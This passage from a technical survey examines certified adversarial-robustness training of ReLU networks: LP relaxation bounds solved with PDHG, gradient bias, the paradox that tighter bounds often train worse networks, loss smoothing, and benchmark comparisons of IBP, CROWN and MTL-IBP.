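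*First-Order Primal-Dual Repairs for Scalable Branch and Bound* (Pivi, Liu and Lodi, 2026) analyses how quickly such bounds converge for a wider class of problems. It covers bounds that penalise the dual error, as $D$ does, and bounds that repair the dual variables to remove it. For a linear objective, the gap between the penalised bound and the optimum is at most a constant times the solver's residual. The constant grows with the size of the box, so wide pre-activation bounds again make an unfinished solve less useful.

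### Rounding errors

The derivation assumes exact arithmetic, but a computer rounds the result of every operation, so a computed bound of 0.000001 might really be negative. A rigorous certificate therefore needs directed rounding, which rounds each intermediate result in the safe direction. *AI-Assisted Discovery of Convex Relaxations via Dual Agents* (2026) applies directed rounding to the output of a conic solver, checking the dual point with interval arithmetic and subtracting a penalty for every rounding error. The pre-activation bounds must also account for rounding, since $D$ is valid only if they are. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020) describes GPUPoly, a verifier that accounts for floating-point error on the GPU and handles networks with up to about a million neurons. Rounding errors this small don't matter during training, so only the final certification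 needs to account for them.

### Warm starts between training steps

PDHG can start from any point, including the solution it found for the same image in the previous epoch. Any multipliers with the right signs give a valid bound, so the old ones still work after the weights have changed, as long as $D$ is evaluated with the new weights and limits. If the weights have changed little, that bound may already be fairly tight, and a few iterations may be enough to improve it.

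Storing the solutions is feasible for a small network. If clipping enforces the pixel limits, the final program for two layers of 100 neurons each has 1,184 variables and at most 800 multipliers. The solutions of all 540,000 final programs for MNIST take about 4.3 GB in single precision. The method works less well if training randomly crops or flips the images, because the stored solution then belongs to a slightly different input.

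A solver can also reuse solutions within one image. *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms* (2021) reports solving an image's nine output LPs in Gurobi by starting each from the previous LP's solution. The LPs must then be solved in sequence, so a batched solver would have to give up this reuse.

Warm starts gave mixed results in Xu and Teng's tests. Baicev and colleagues simulated a portfolio strategy that required solving thousands of quadratic programs, and found that warm starts and batching together reduced solving time by one to two orders of magnitude relative to interior-point solvers. Neither study changed the constraint matrix as much as a weight update does.

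### How an unfinished solve biases the gradient

The value gradient is a product of primal and dual solutions, so errors in either distort it. If we hold the multipliers fixed but let $l$ and $u$ vary with the weights, differentiating $D$ in the example gives these gradients for the weights of $z_1$.

| Iterations | $\lambda$ | Bound | Gradient for the weights of $z_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | (−1, −1, 1) |
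| 10 | 0.82 | 0.63 | (−1, −1, 0.18) |
| 14 | 1.14 | −0.12 | (−1.14, −1.14, 0) |
| Converged | 1 | 1 | (−1, −1, 0) |

The first row is the IBP gradient and the last is the LP gradient. Stopping early therefore biases training towards IBP in this example, while overshooting makes the gradient too large. The looser bound also raises the factor $p_j$, which is 0.35 after ten iterations instead of 0.27.

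The bias can persist even when the bound has almost converged. The margin can be written as $9 - w\,\text{ReLU}(z_1) - \text{ReLU}(z_2)$ with $w = 1$. The LP solution has $a_1 = 4$, so the derivative of the LP bound with respect to $w$ is −4. But in the formula for $D$, $a_1$ takes one of its limits, 5 if $\lambda < w$ and 0 if $\lambda > w$, so the derivative of $D$ is −5 or 0, however close $\lambda$ is to 1.

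One remedy is to use PDHG's own value of $a_1$, which is 4.11 after ten iterations and converges to 4. However, the result is no longer the gradient of the bound used in the loss, and it can be less accurate for other weights. For the weights of $z_1$, this method gives (−0.82, −0.59, 0.23) after ten iterations.

Repairing the multipliers works better. If we set the first multiplier equal to $w$, the coefficient of $a_1$ in the Lagrangian is zero for every $w$, and the derivative is exactly −4. In a deeper network, the backward recursion of Wong and Kolter's dual network makes this repair at every layer. The recursion needs a slope $\alpha_i$ for each unstable neuron, which we can compute from the approximate solution by dividing the neuron's multiplier on $a \ge z$ by the sum of its multipliers on $a \ge z$ and $a \ge 0$. Automatic differentiation of the recursion then gives the gradient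 of a valid bound. Except at ties, this gradient approaches the gradient of the LP's optimal value as the slopes converge.

Used this way, PDHG is an alternative to α-CROWN's gradient ascent for choosing the slopes. For fixed pre-activation bounds, PDHG converges to the LP bound, which gradient ascent may not reach. Nobody seems to have tested this combination.

### Use in verification and training

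Verification researchers have long used the idea behind $D$. *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* (2018) derives a dual of the triangle LP in which each neuron's contribution has a closed form. The convex-barrier paper runs dual solvers of this kind on a GPU, and α-CROWN is also a specialised dual solver. Guan and colleagues explain that such verifiers can avoid solving LPs exactly, partly because branch and bound uses only the sign of the bound. A training loss is more demanding because it also depends on the bound's size.

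PDHG has only recently come into use in this area. BatchLP tests it on verification problems, and *GEAR* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses it in a nonlinear-programming solver that grew out of neural-network verification. GEAR bounds thousands of boxes at once with the closed form above, improving the multipliers by a fixed number of gradient steps. Because these steps can stop far from the optimum, it also runs batched PDHG and keeps the best bound. GEAR solved 421 of 505 test problems within three minutes each, compared with 401 for Gurobi.

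No published work seems to have used PDLP, cuPDLPx, H-PDLP or a batched PDHG solver for certified training. Tsay suggested using GPU solvers to speed up training on LP relaxations, but didn't test one. The training times estimated above are therefore extrapolated from tests on other problems, and the number of PDHG iterations needed for a useful training bound is unknown.

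## Do tighter bounds train better networks?

Faster solvers help certified training only if the tighter bound leads to a better network, and experience with other bounds suggests it may not. Networks trained on IBP have often reached higher certified accuracy than networks trained on tighter bounds. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) tested this systematically and looked for the cause.

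### The paradox of certified training

Jovanović and colleagues trained identical networks on five bounds and certified each network with the bound used to train it. Four are IBP, CROWN-IBP, CROWN, and Wong and Kolter's bound. The fifth, hBox, treats affine layers and stable neurons exactly but replaces every unstable ReLU with an interval. To measure tightness, they took an ordinarily trained MNIST network, plotted the share of inputs that each bound certified at each radius, and computed the area under each curve.

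The table gives certified accuracies in per cent for convolutional networks. The radius is 0.3 for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. In the table, CROWN-IBP means training on that bound throughout, without the usual switch to IBP.

| Training bound | Tightness | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8 | 52.0 | 28.9 | 29.0 |
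| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7 | 47.1 | 23.6 | 20.0 |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4 | 40.0 | 27.5 | 24.3 |
| Wong and Kolter | 3.00 | 69.8 | 34.0 | 24.5 | 22.8 |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2 | 31.5 | 23.4 | out of memory |

On Fashion-MNIST, the ranking by accuracy is exactly the reverse of the ranking by tightness. IBP did worse than another method only once in the study, on a fully connected Fashion-MNIST network, where CROWN-IBP reached 41.1% and IBP 40.4%. The pattern held under changes to the initialisation, optimiser, learning rate and regularisation.

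If one bound is never looser than another, it certifies every input that the other does, so the best certified accuracy it allows is at least as high. Jovanović and colleagues prove this for any such pair of bounds, and it covers the LP bound, which is at least as tight as IBP and CROWN when all three use the same pre-activation bounds. The paradox therefore can't come from a lack of good weights. Leaving overfitting aside, it must arise because gradient descent finds worse weights when it follows a tighter bound.

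### Does the LP bound jump?

Jovanović and colleagues blame two properties of the loss, and the first is discontinuity. Take a network with one input $x$ between −1 and 1, one neuron with pre-activation $z = x + w$, and output $1 + \text{ReLU}(z)$. For any $w$ between −1 and 1, the smallest true output is 1. The pre-activation bounds are $w - 1$ and $w + 1$, so CROWN (called DeepPoly in some papers) sets its lower slope $\alpha$ to 0 if $w \le 0$, giving a lower bound of 1 on the output, and to 1 if $w > 0$, giving a lower bound of $w$. The bound therefore drops from 1 to 0 as $w$ rises through zero. Just to the right of zero, the gradient is 1, which doesn't reflect the much better bound a tiny step to the left.

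hBox jumps when a neuron becomes stable. Jovanović and colleagues prove that IBP and Wong and Kolter's bound never jump. In Wong and Kolter's bound, the slope $u/(u-l)$ tends to 1 as a neuron approaches always being on and to 0 as it approaches always being off, so the formulas for stable and unstable neurons meet.

They don't consider the exact LP bound. It involves no rule for picking a slope, and in the example it equals 1 for every $w$ between −1 and 1. The following derivation, which goes beyond their paper, shows that it never jumps in general. For any neuron with $l < u$, stable or not, the LP allows

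$$\text{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; a \;\le\; U(z), \qquad U(z) = \text{ReLU}(l) + \frac{\text{ReLU}(u) - \text{ReLU}(l)}{u - l}\,(z - l).$$

For a stable neuron the two sides coincide. Every permitted $a$ has the form $(1-t)\,\text{ReLU}(z) + t\,U(z)$ for some $t$ between 0 and 1. Once we fix the perturbed input $x'$ and one $t$ for each of the $n$ neurons, a forward pass determines the margin $m$. The LP bound is therefore

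$$V(\theta) = \min_{x' \in B(x),\; t \in [0,1]^n} m(x', t; \theta).$$

This is the minimum of a continuous function over a closed and bounded set that doesn't depend on the weights, so it changes continuously with the weights, provided $l$ and $u$ do too. IBP's limits are continuous, and if linear programs supply the limits instead, the same argument applies to each program, layer by layer. When $l < u$ for every neuron, the argument also shows that $V$ is locally Lipschitz, which De Wolf and Smeers's generalised gradient requires.

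In practice, a solver could bring back small jumps, because the number of iterations it needs to reach its tolerance can change abruptly as the weights change. These jumps are no larger than the solver's error.

### Curvature

The second property, sensitivity, describes how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. Jovanović and colleagues shift the first layer's weights by a distance $\delta$ along the gradient and write the output bound as a ratio of two polynomials in $\delta$. The sensitivity is the highest degree that can occur. For IBP it is 1, because interval arithmetic only adds, scales and clips, so the bound consists of straight pieces. The other bounds use the slope $u/(u-l)$, which is a ratio, and each layer multiplies and adds such ratios. For two hidden layers of 100 neurons, their formulas allow a degree of up to 20,100 for CROWN-IBP and 60,000 for CROWN and for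 Wong and Kolter's bound. These are upper limits. A high degree allows many bumps, where gradient descent can get stuck, but doesn't guarantee them.

The LP bound contains the same slopes, so it must be curved too. For example, another small network from the same paper subtracts two identical neurons, $\text{ReLU}(x + w) - \text{ReLU}(x + w)$, so its true output is always zero. Solving the LP by hand gives a lower bound of $-(1 - w^2)/2$ for $w$ between −1 and 1.

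| $w$ | True minimum | IBP | hBox | LP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.375 |
| 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0 | −1.9 | −1.9 | −0.095 |
| 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 |

The IBP bound falls linearly as $w$ increases, so raising it always means lowering $w$ until both neurons are off. Beyond $w = 1$ the bound is flat and gives no gradient. The LP bound is a parabola with its minimum at zero. Gradient ascent from a positive $w$ switches both neurons permanently on, and from a negative $w$ it switches them off. The bound becomes exact in both cases. The LP bound therefore allows a solution that IBP rules out, but the result of training depends on the initial value of $w$.

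In Jovanović and colleagues' scheme, the LP bound would be continuous but sensitive. Wong and Kolter's bound is also both, and an MNIST network trained with it reached 69.8%, compared with 86.8% for IBP. Continuity alone is therefore no reason to expect LP training to succeed.

### Kinks

*Towards Better Understanding of Training Certifiably Robust Models against Adversarial Examples* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2021) examined how quickly the gradient changes between training steps on CIFAR-10 as the radius is raised gradually to 8/255. Early on, when the radius was small, the two tight bounds gave lower losses (0.85 for Wong and Kolter's bound and 1.20 for CROWN-IBP) than IBP (1.64). By the end, IBP had the lowest test error at 73.19%, followed by Wong and Kolter's bound at 73.91% and CROWN-IBP at 75.82%. With the two tight bounds, the loss also varied much more along the gradient direction,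 and successive gradients often pointed in quite different directions.

They trace this to the linear function that replaces the network in a CROWN-type bound. Its coefficients on the input, $g$, enter the bound through $\epsilon\|g\|_1$, which has a kink wherever a coefficient changes sign. Their theorem limits how much the gradient can change in one step, and one term of the limit, $2\epsilon\|\nabla g\|$, doesn't shrink as the step gets smaller. The LP bound has the same kinks. In the example network with a variable weight $w$ on $x_2$, the coefficient on $x_2$ is $-(w-1)/2$, which changes sign at $w = 1$. The theorem's term equals 2 × 1 × ½ = 1, and the slope of the LP bound also changes by 1 there, from 0 to −1.

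For IBP, $g$ is zero, so the term vanishes. But IBP has its own kinks wherever a weight or a pre-activation limit crosses zero, and the theorem assumes that this part of the bound is smooth. The measured gradients support the claim that IBP is easier to optimise more strongly than the theorem does.

Lee and colleagues also designed a bound with many lower slopes set to zero, so that $g$ would change more smoothly. It was about as tight as CROWN-IBP at the start of training, and training with it gave a final test error of 70.92%, lower than IBP's. This suggests that a tight bound can train a network well if its loss is smooth enough.

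### How strong is the explanation?

Comparing five existing bounds can't separate the causes, because they differ in many ways at once. Jovanović and colleagues therefore tried to improve the tight bounds one property at a time, but improving one property tended to worsen another, and none of the modified bounds beat IBP.

They also deliberately loosened IBP's bounds. One version widened every pre-activation range by a constant $\omega$ on each side. Another widened it by an amount between 0 and $\omega$ that follows a sawtooth with $F$ jumps per unit, so its bounds are always tighter than the first version's. With $\omega = 1.5$ on MNIST, constant widening gave a certified accuracy of 77.3%. The sawtooth gave 79.6% with one jump per unit, 76.7% with 100, 71.9% with 300 and 11.3% with 1,000. A network that always answers "one" would score about the same as the last of these.

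The extra tightness helped more than a few jumps hurt, but training collapsed with very many jumps. The sawtooth is also steep between its jumps, which multiplies the gradient through each limit by $1 + \omega F$, or about 1,500 in the last case. These misleading gradients might have caused the collapse as much as the jumps did.

### Gaussian loss smoothing

If the shape of the loss is the problem, smoothing it should help the tight bounds most. Balauca and colleagues tested this by replacing the loss at the weights $\theta$ with its average over randomly perturbed weights:

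$$L_s(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,[L(\theta + \xi)], \qquad \xi \sim \mathcal{N}(0, s^2 I).$$

They prove that the smoothed loss is continuous and infinitely differentiable if $L$ doesn't grow too fast, and that smoothing makes local minima shallower. The noise level $s$ must be chosen carefully. On a small MNIST network, $s = 10^{-6}$ left a bad local minimum in place, $5 \times 10^{-5}$ removed it, and $5 \times 10^{-4}$ flattened the loss almost completely.

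Nobody can compute the average exactly for a real network, so they used two estimators:

- **PGPE** (policy gradients with parameter-based exploration) evaluates the loss at pairs of points $\theta + \xi_i$ and $\theta - \xi_i$ and adds up the directions $\xi_i$, each multiplied by the difference between its two losses. It needs no derivatives of the bound, but it needs many samples. The main experiments used 256.
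- **RGS** (randomised gradient smoothing) averages ordinary gradients at a few perturbed points. Two were enough.

The one-neuron example shows how the two estimators treat jumps differently. At $w = 0.05$ the CROWN bound has slope 1. PGPE estimates the slope of the smoothed bound, which is −2.83 with $s = 0.1$ and correctly points back across the jump to the better value. RGS averages the slopes on the two sides of the jump, 0 and 1, and gets 0.69, because the gradient at any single point doesn't reflect the jump. Balauca and colleagues acknowledge that RGS doesn't recover the smoothed gradient of a discontinuous loss.

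Their main comparison used a three-layer network with about 5,000 parameters on MNIST at a radius of 0.1, and they certified robustness by branch and bound. The table gives certified accuracies in per cent.

| Training bound | Ordinary gradient | PGPE | RGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 91.23 | 87.02 | 90.46 |
| CROWN-IBP | 88.76 | 90.23 | 90.71 |
| CROWN | 90.04 | 91.53 | 91.88 |

IBP gives the best result with ordinary gradients, but the tightest bound gives the best result with either form of smoothing. The best smoothed result is only 0.65 percentage points above the best unsmoothed one, but the change in ranking supports the view that a bad loss surface had made the tight bounds less effective for training. The RGS column is the fairer test, because the PGPE runs started from adversarially trained networks and the ordinary runs didn't.

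RGS did slightly better than PGPE here, although it can't correct for jumps. Its lead was larger on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 41.14% to 38.95%. This suggests that kinks and bumps, which RGS averages out, matter more than jumps, at least for these networks. But PGPE did better on an even smaller network with 1,100 parameters, where CROWN reached 68.47% with ordinary gradients, 82.66% with RGS and 85.00% with PGPE. Balauca and colleagues attribute PGPE's advantage to the small number of parameters, which 256 samples cover better.

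### The advantage depends on the radius

Balauca and colleagues then used RGS on five-layer networks. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, a network with 281,000 parameters reached a certified accuracy of 45.36% with IBP, 53.16% with CROWN and ordinary gradients, and 54.91% with CROWN and RGS. The best competing method, MTL-IBP, which mixes an adversarial loss with an IBP loss, reached 53.81%. On a wider network, CROWN with RGS reached 59.34%, compared with 56.36% for MTL-IBP.

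CROWN beat IBP by nearly eight points here without any smoothing, contrary to the paradox. This is consistent with the results of Jovanović and colleagues, who tested only large radii and certified each network with the bound used to train it. With a small radius and a strong verifier, training with a tighter bound can produce a better network, even with ordinary gradients.

At large radii, smoothing did not give the tight bound a meaningful advantage over IBP. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, CROWN with RGS reached 25.25%, compared with 29.12% for IBP. Continuing to train the IBP network with CROWN and RGS gave 29.25%, a negligible gain. Balauca and colleagues suggest that a large radius leaves so many neurons unstable that the network needs strong regularisation before a verifier can handle it, and that a tighter bound regularises less than IBP does.

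Training on the tight bound also takes a lot of compute. On the smaller CIFAR-10 network, CROWN with RGS used 2.2 GPU-hours per epoch, or about 350 for the full 160 epochs. MTL-IBP needed 3 hours and 10 minutes in total on the same type of GPU. RGS accounts for only a factor of two in this difference, and nearly all the rest comes from evaluating CROWN. PGPE would have needed about 48 GPU-hours per epoch.

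### Which functions can a network express under each bound?

Other work studies, independently of training, which functions a ReLU network can compute while a given bound stays exact. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, call a bound precise for a network if it gives the true minimum and maximum output on every input box.

For functions of one variable, tighter bounds are precise for more functions. Earlier work showed that no network can compute $|x|$ with precise IBP bounds. The triangle relaxation is precise for all convex piecewise linear functions, and it allows more ways for the network to compute them. For $x$ between −1 and 1, the true range of $|x|$ is 0 to 1, and two possible networks give the following ranges.

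| Network | IBP | Lower slope fixed at 0 | Triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| −x + 2 ReLU(x) | −1 to 3 | −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

A convex function with $n$ bends can be written as a straight line plus $n$ ReLUs. Each ReLU can face left or right, so $2^n$ such networks represent the function. The triangle relaxation is precise for all of them, but a fixed slope is precise only for some. Baader and colleagues conclude that training on a tighter bound greatly increases the number of acceptable networks that gradient descent can find, and they expect better performance if someone can solve the optimisation problems.

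With two or more inputs, even the triangle relaxation cannot always give exact bounds. The function $\max(x, y) = y + \text{ReLU}(x - y)$ never exceeds 1 when both inputs lie between 0 and 1, but the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.5. Baader and colleagues prove that every other finite ReLU network computing this function also has inexact bounds on some box. Only methods that relax several neurons together could give exact bounds on every box.

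This limit applies to exact bounds and doesn't cap certified accuracy, because certifying an image requires only a positive margin on one small box, not the exact range on every box. Baader and colleagues also cite an earlier theorem that, for any continuous function, some network can approximate it with IBP bounds accurate to within any chosen error. Still, the results suggest that a network may have to be larger or more complex to work with a looser bound.

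### What the best methods do now

The best current methods mix IBP with an adversarial attack instead of tightening the bound, and verify the network afterwards. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) reimplemented the main methods, fixed errors in how earlier code handled batch normalisation, and tuned every method equally. Among these methods, SABR applies IBP to a small box around an adversarial example, TAPS applies IBP to the first part of the network and an attack to the rest, and STAPS combines SABR and TAPS. The table gives certified accuracies in per cent for a seven-layer network. TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

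| Method | MNIST, 0.1 | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 98.26 | 93.80 | 55.99 | 35.28 | 19.82 |
| CROWN-IBP | 98.21 | 93.90 | 57.11 | 32.59 | 22.14 |
| SABR | 98.40 | 93.68 | 63.61 | 35.34 | 20.96 |
| TAPS | 98.52 | 93.95 | 61.27 | 35.25 | 21.58 |
| STAPS | 98.47 | 93.64 | 64.21 | 35.11 | 22.31 |
| MTL-IBP | 98.37 | 93.90 | 64.41 | 35.41 | 27.73 |

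The radius also matters here. CROWN-IBP, the only method in the table with a tighter bound than IBP, beats IBP by one to two points on TinyImageNet and on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, but loses by nearly three at 8/255. Mixing an attack into training gains about eight points at 2/255 and almost nothing at 8/255.

Mao and colleagues also measured how close the trained networks' IBP bounds were to the best possible bounds. At small radii, the networks with the highest certified accuracy had the loosest IBP bounds. In these networks, IBP acts as a mild regulariser that keeps them easy enough for the verifier to certify, while the IBP bounds themselves certify little.

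The mixing weights confirm this. CC-IBP, a close relative of MTL-IBP, replaces each margin in the loss with

$$(1 - \alpha)\, m_j^{\text{attack}} + \alpha\, \underline m_j^{\text{IBP}}.$$

*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) used $\alpha = 0.01$ for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 0.5 at 8/255. In the original example network, the true margin is 3, the attack found 4, and IBP gave −1. The two settings produce margins of 3.95 and 1.5 for that network.

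De Palma added distillation to this loss. An adversarially trained teacher has good accuracy but is nearly impossible to verify. Branch and bound certified 1.2% of 500 test images for the CIFAR-10 teacher at 2/255. The student learns to reproduce the activations of the teacher's last hidden layer, while the CC-IBP loss keeps the student verifiable. The table gives averages over six runs, in per cent. ImageNet64 is a downscaled version of ImageNet with 1,000 classes.

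| Data set and radius | Certified accuracy, without → with teacher | Standard accuracy, without → with teacher |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 63.51 → 64.43 | 79.83 → 81.59 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 34.89 → 35.05 | 54.13 → 55.18 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 26.45 → 27.61 | 41.31 → 43.86 |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 13.56 → 14.12 | 26.41 → 28.62 |

The gain in certified accuracy at 8/255 is within the variation between runs. SortNet, an architecture whose design limits how fast its output can change, has the highest certified accuracy at that radius in De Palma's comparison (40.39%). No choice of training bound has brought an ordinary ReLU network close to that.

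Verification now takes longer than training. De Palma's CIFAR-10 student network at 2/255 trained in about four and a half hours, but certifying the test set would take an estimated 30 hours on the same machine.

### What this implies for training on linear programs

None of these experiments trained on the LP bound. Balauca and colleagues came closest when they used PGPE to train their 1,100-parameter network on α-CROWN, whose bound approaches the LP bound as it optimises its slopes. Certified accuracy was 82.46% with IBP and ordinary gradients, 85.00% with CROWN and PGPE, and 85.15% with α-CROWN and PGPE. The difference between α-CROWN and CROWN is 15 images out of 10,000. But they took only one optimisation step, which set every slope to 0 or 1, so the α-CROWN bound may still have been much looser than the LP bound.

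They chose PGPE for this test because they regard α-CROWN as non-differentiable. But the envelope theorem provides a gradient at the optimal slopes, so LP training could use RGS instead. The LP bound should suit RGS better than CROWN does, because the LP bound is locally Lipschitz, by the derivation above. For such a function, the average of the gradients equals the gradient of the average, under mild conditions on its growth, so RGS would estimate the smoothed gradient without the error that jumps cause. With two samples, RGS would double the number of linear programs.

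The LP bound could also replace IBP in a mixed loss. In the example network the LP bound is 1, so the mixed margin would be $4 - 3\alpha$ instead of $4 - 5\alpha$, and it would match the true margin at $\alpha = \tfrac13$ instead of $\tfrac15$. This would allow a larger $\alpha$ without the mixed margin falling below the true margin. That may or may not help, because the best values of $\alpha$ at small radii are far below either figure, which suggests that the bound's regularising effect matters more in these losses than its accuracy.

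Any benefit from training with the LP bound is most likely at small radii, where CROWN already trains better networks than IBP, but how much the LP bound would improve on CROWN is unknown. At large radii, the LP bound would regularise even less than CROWN, so training would probably need to start from an IBP-trained network and might improve little on it.

A larger network may also be a better use of the same computation. Balauca and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 result at 2/255, 59.34%, took about 700 GPU-hours on a network with 1.25 million parameters. De Palma reached 64.43% on a network with about 17 million parameters, in roughly five GPU-hours including the teacher. The GPUs and training recipes differ, but not by enough to explain a more than 100-fold difference in GPU-hours, and exact linear programs would take even longer than CROWN.
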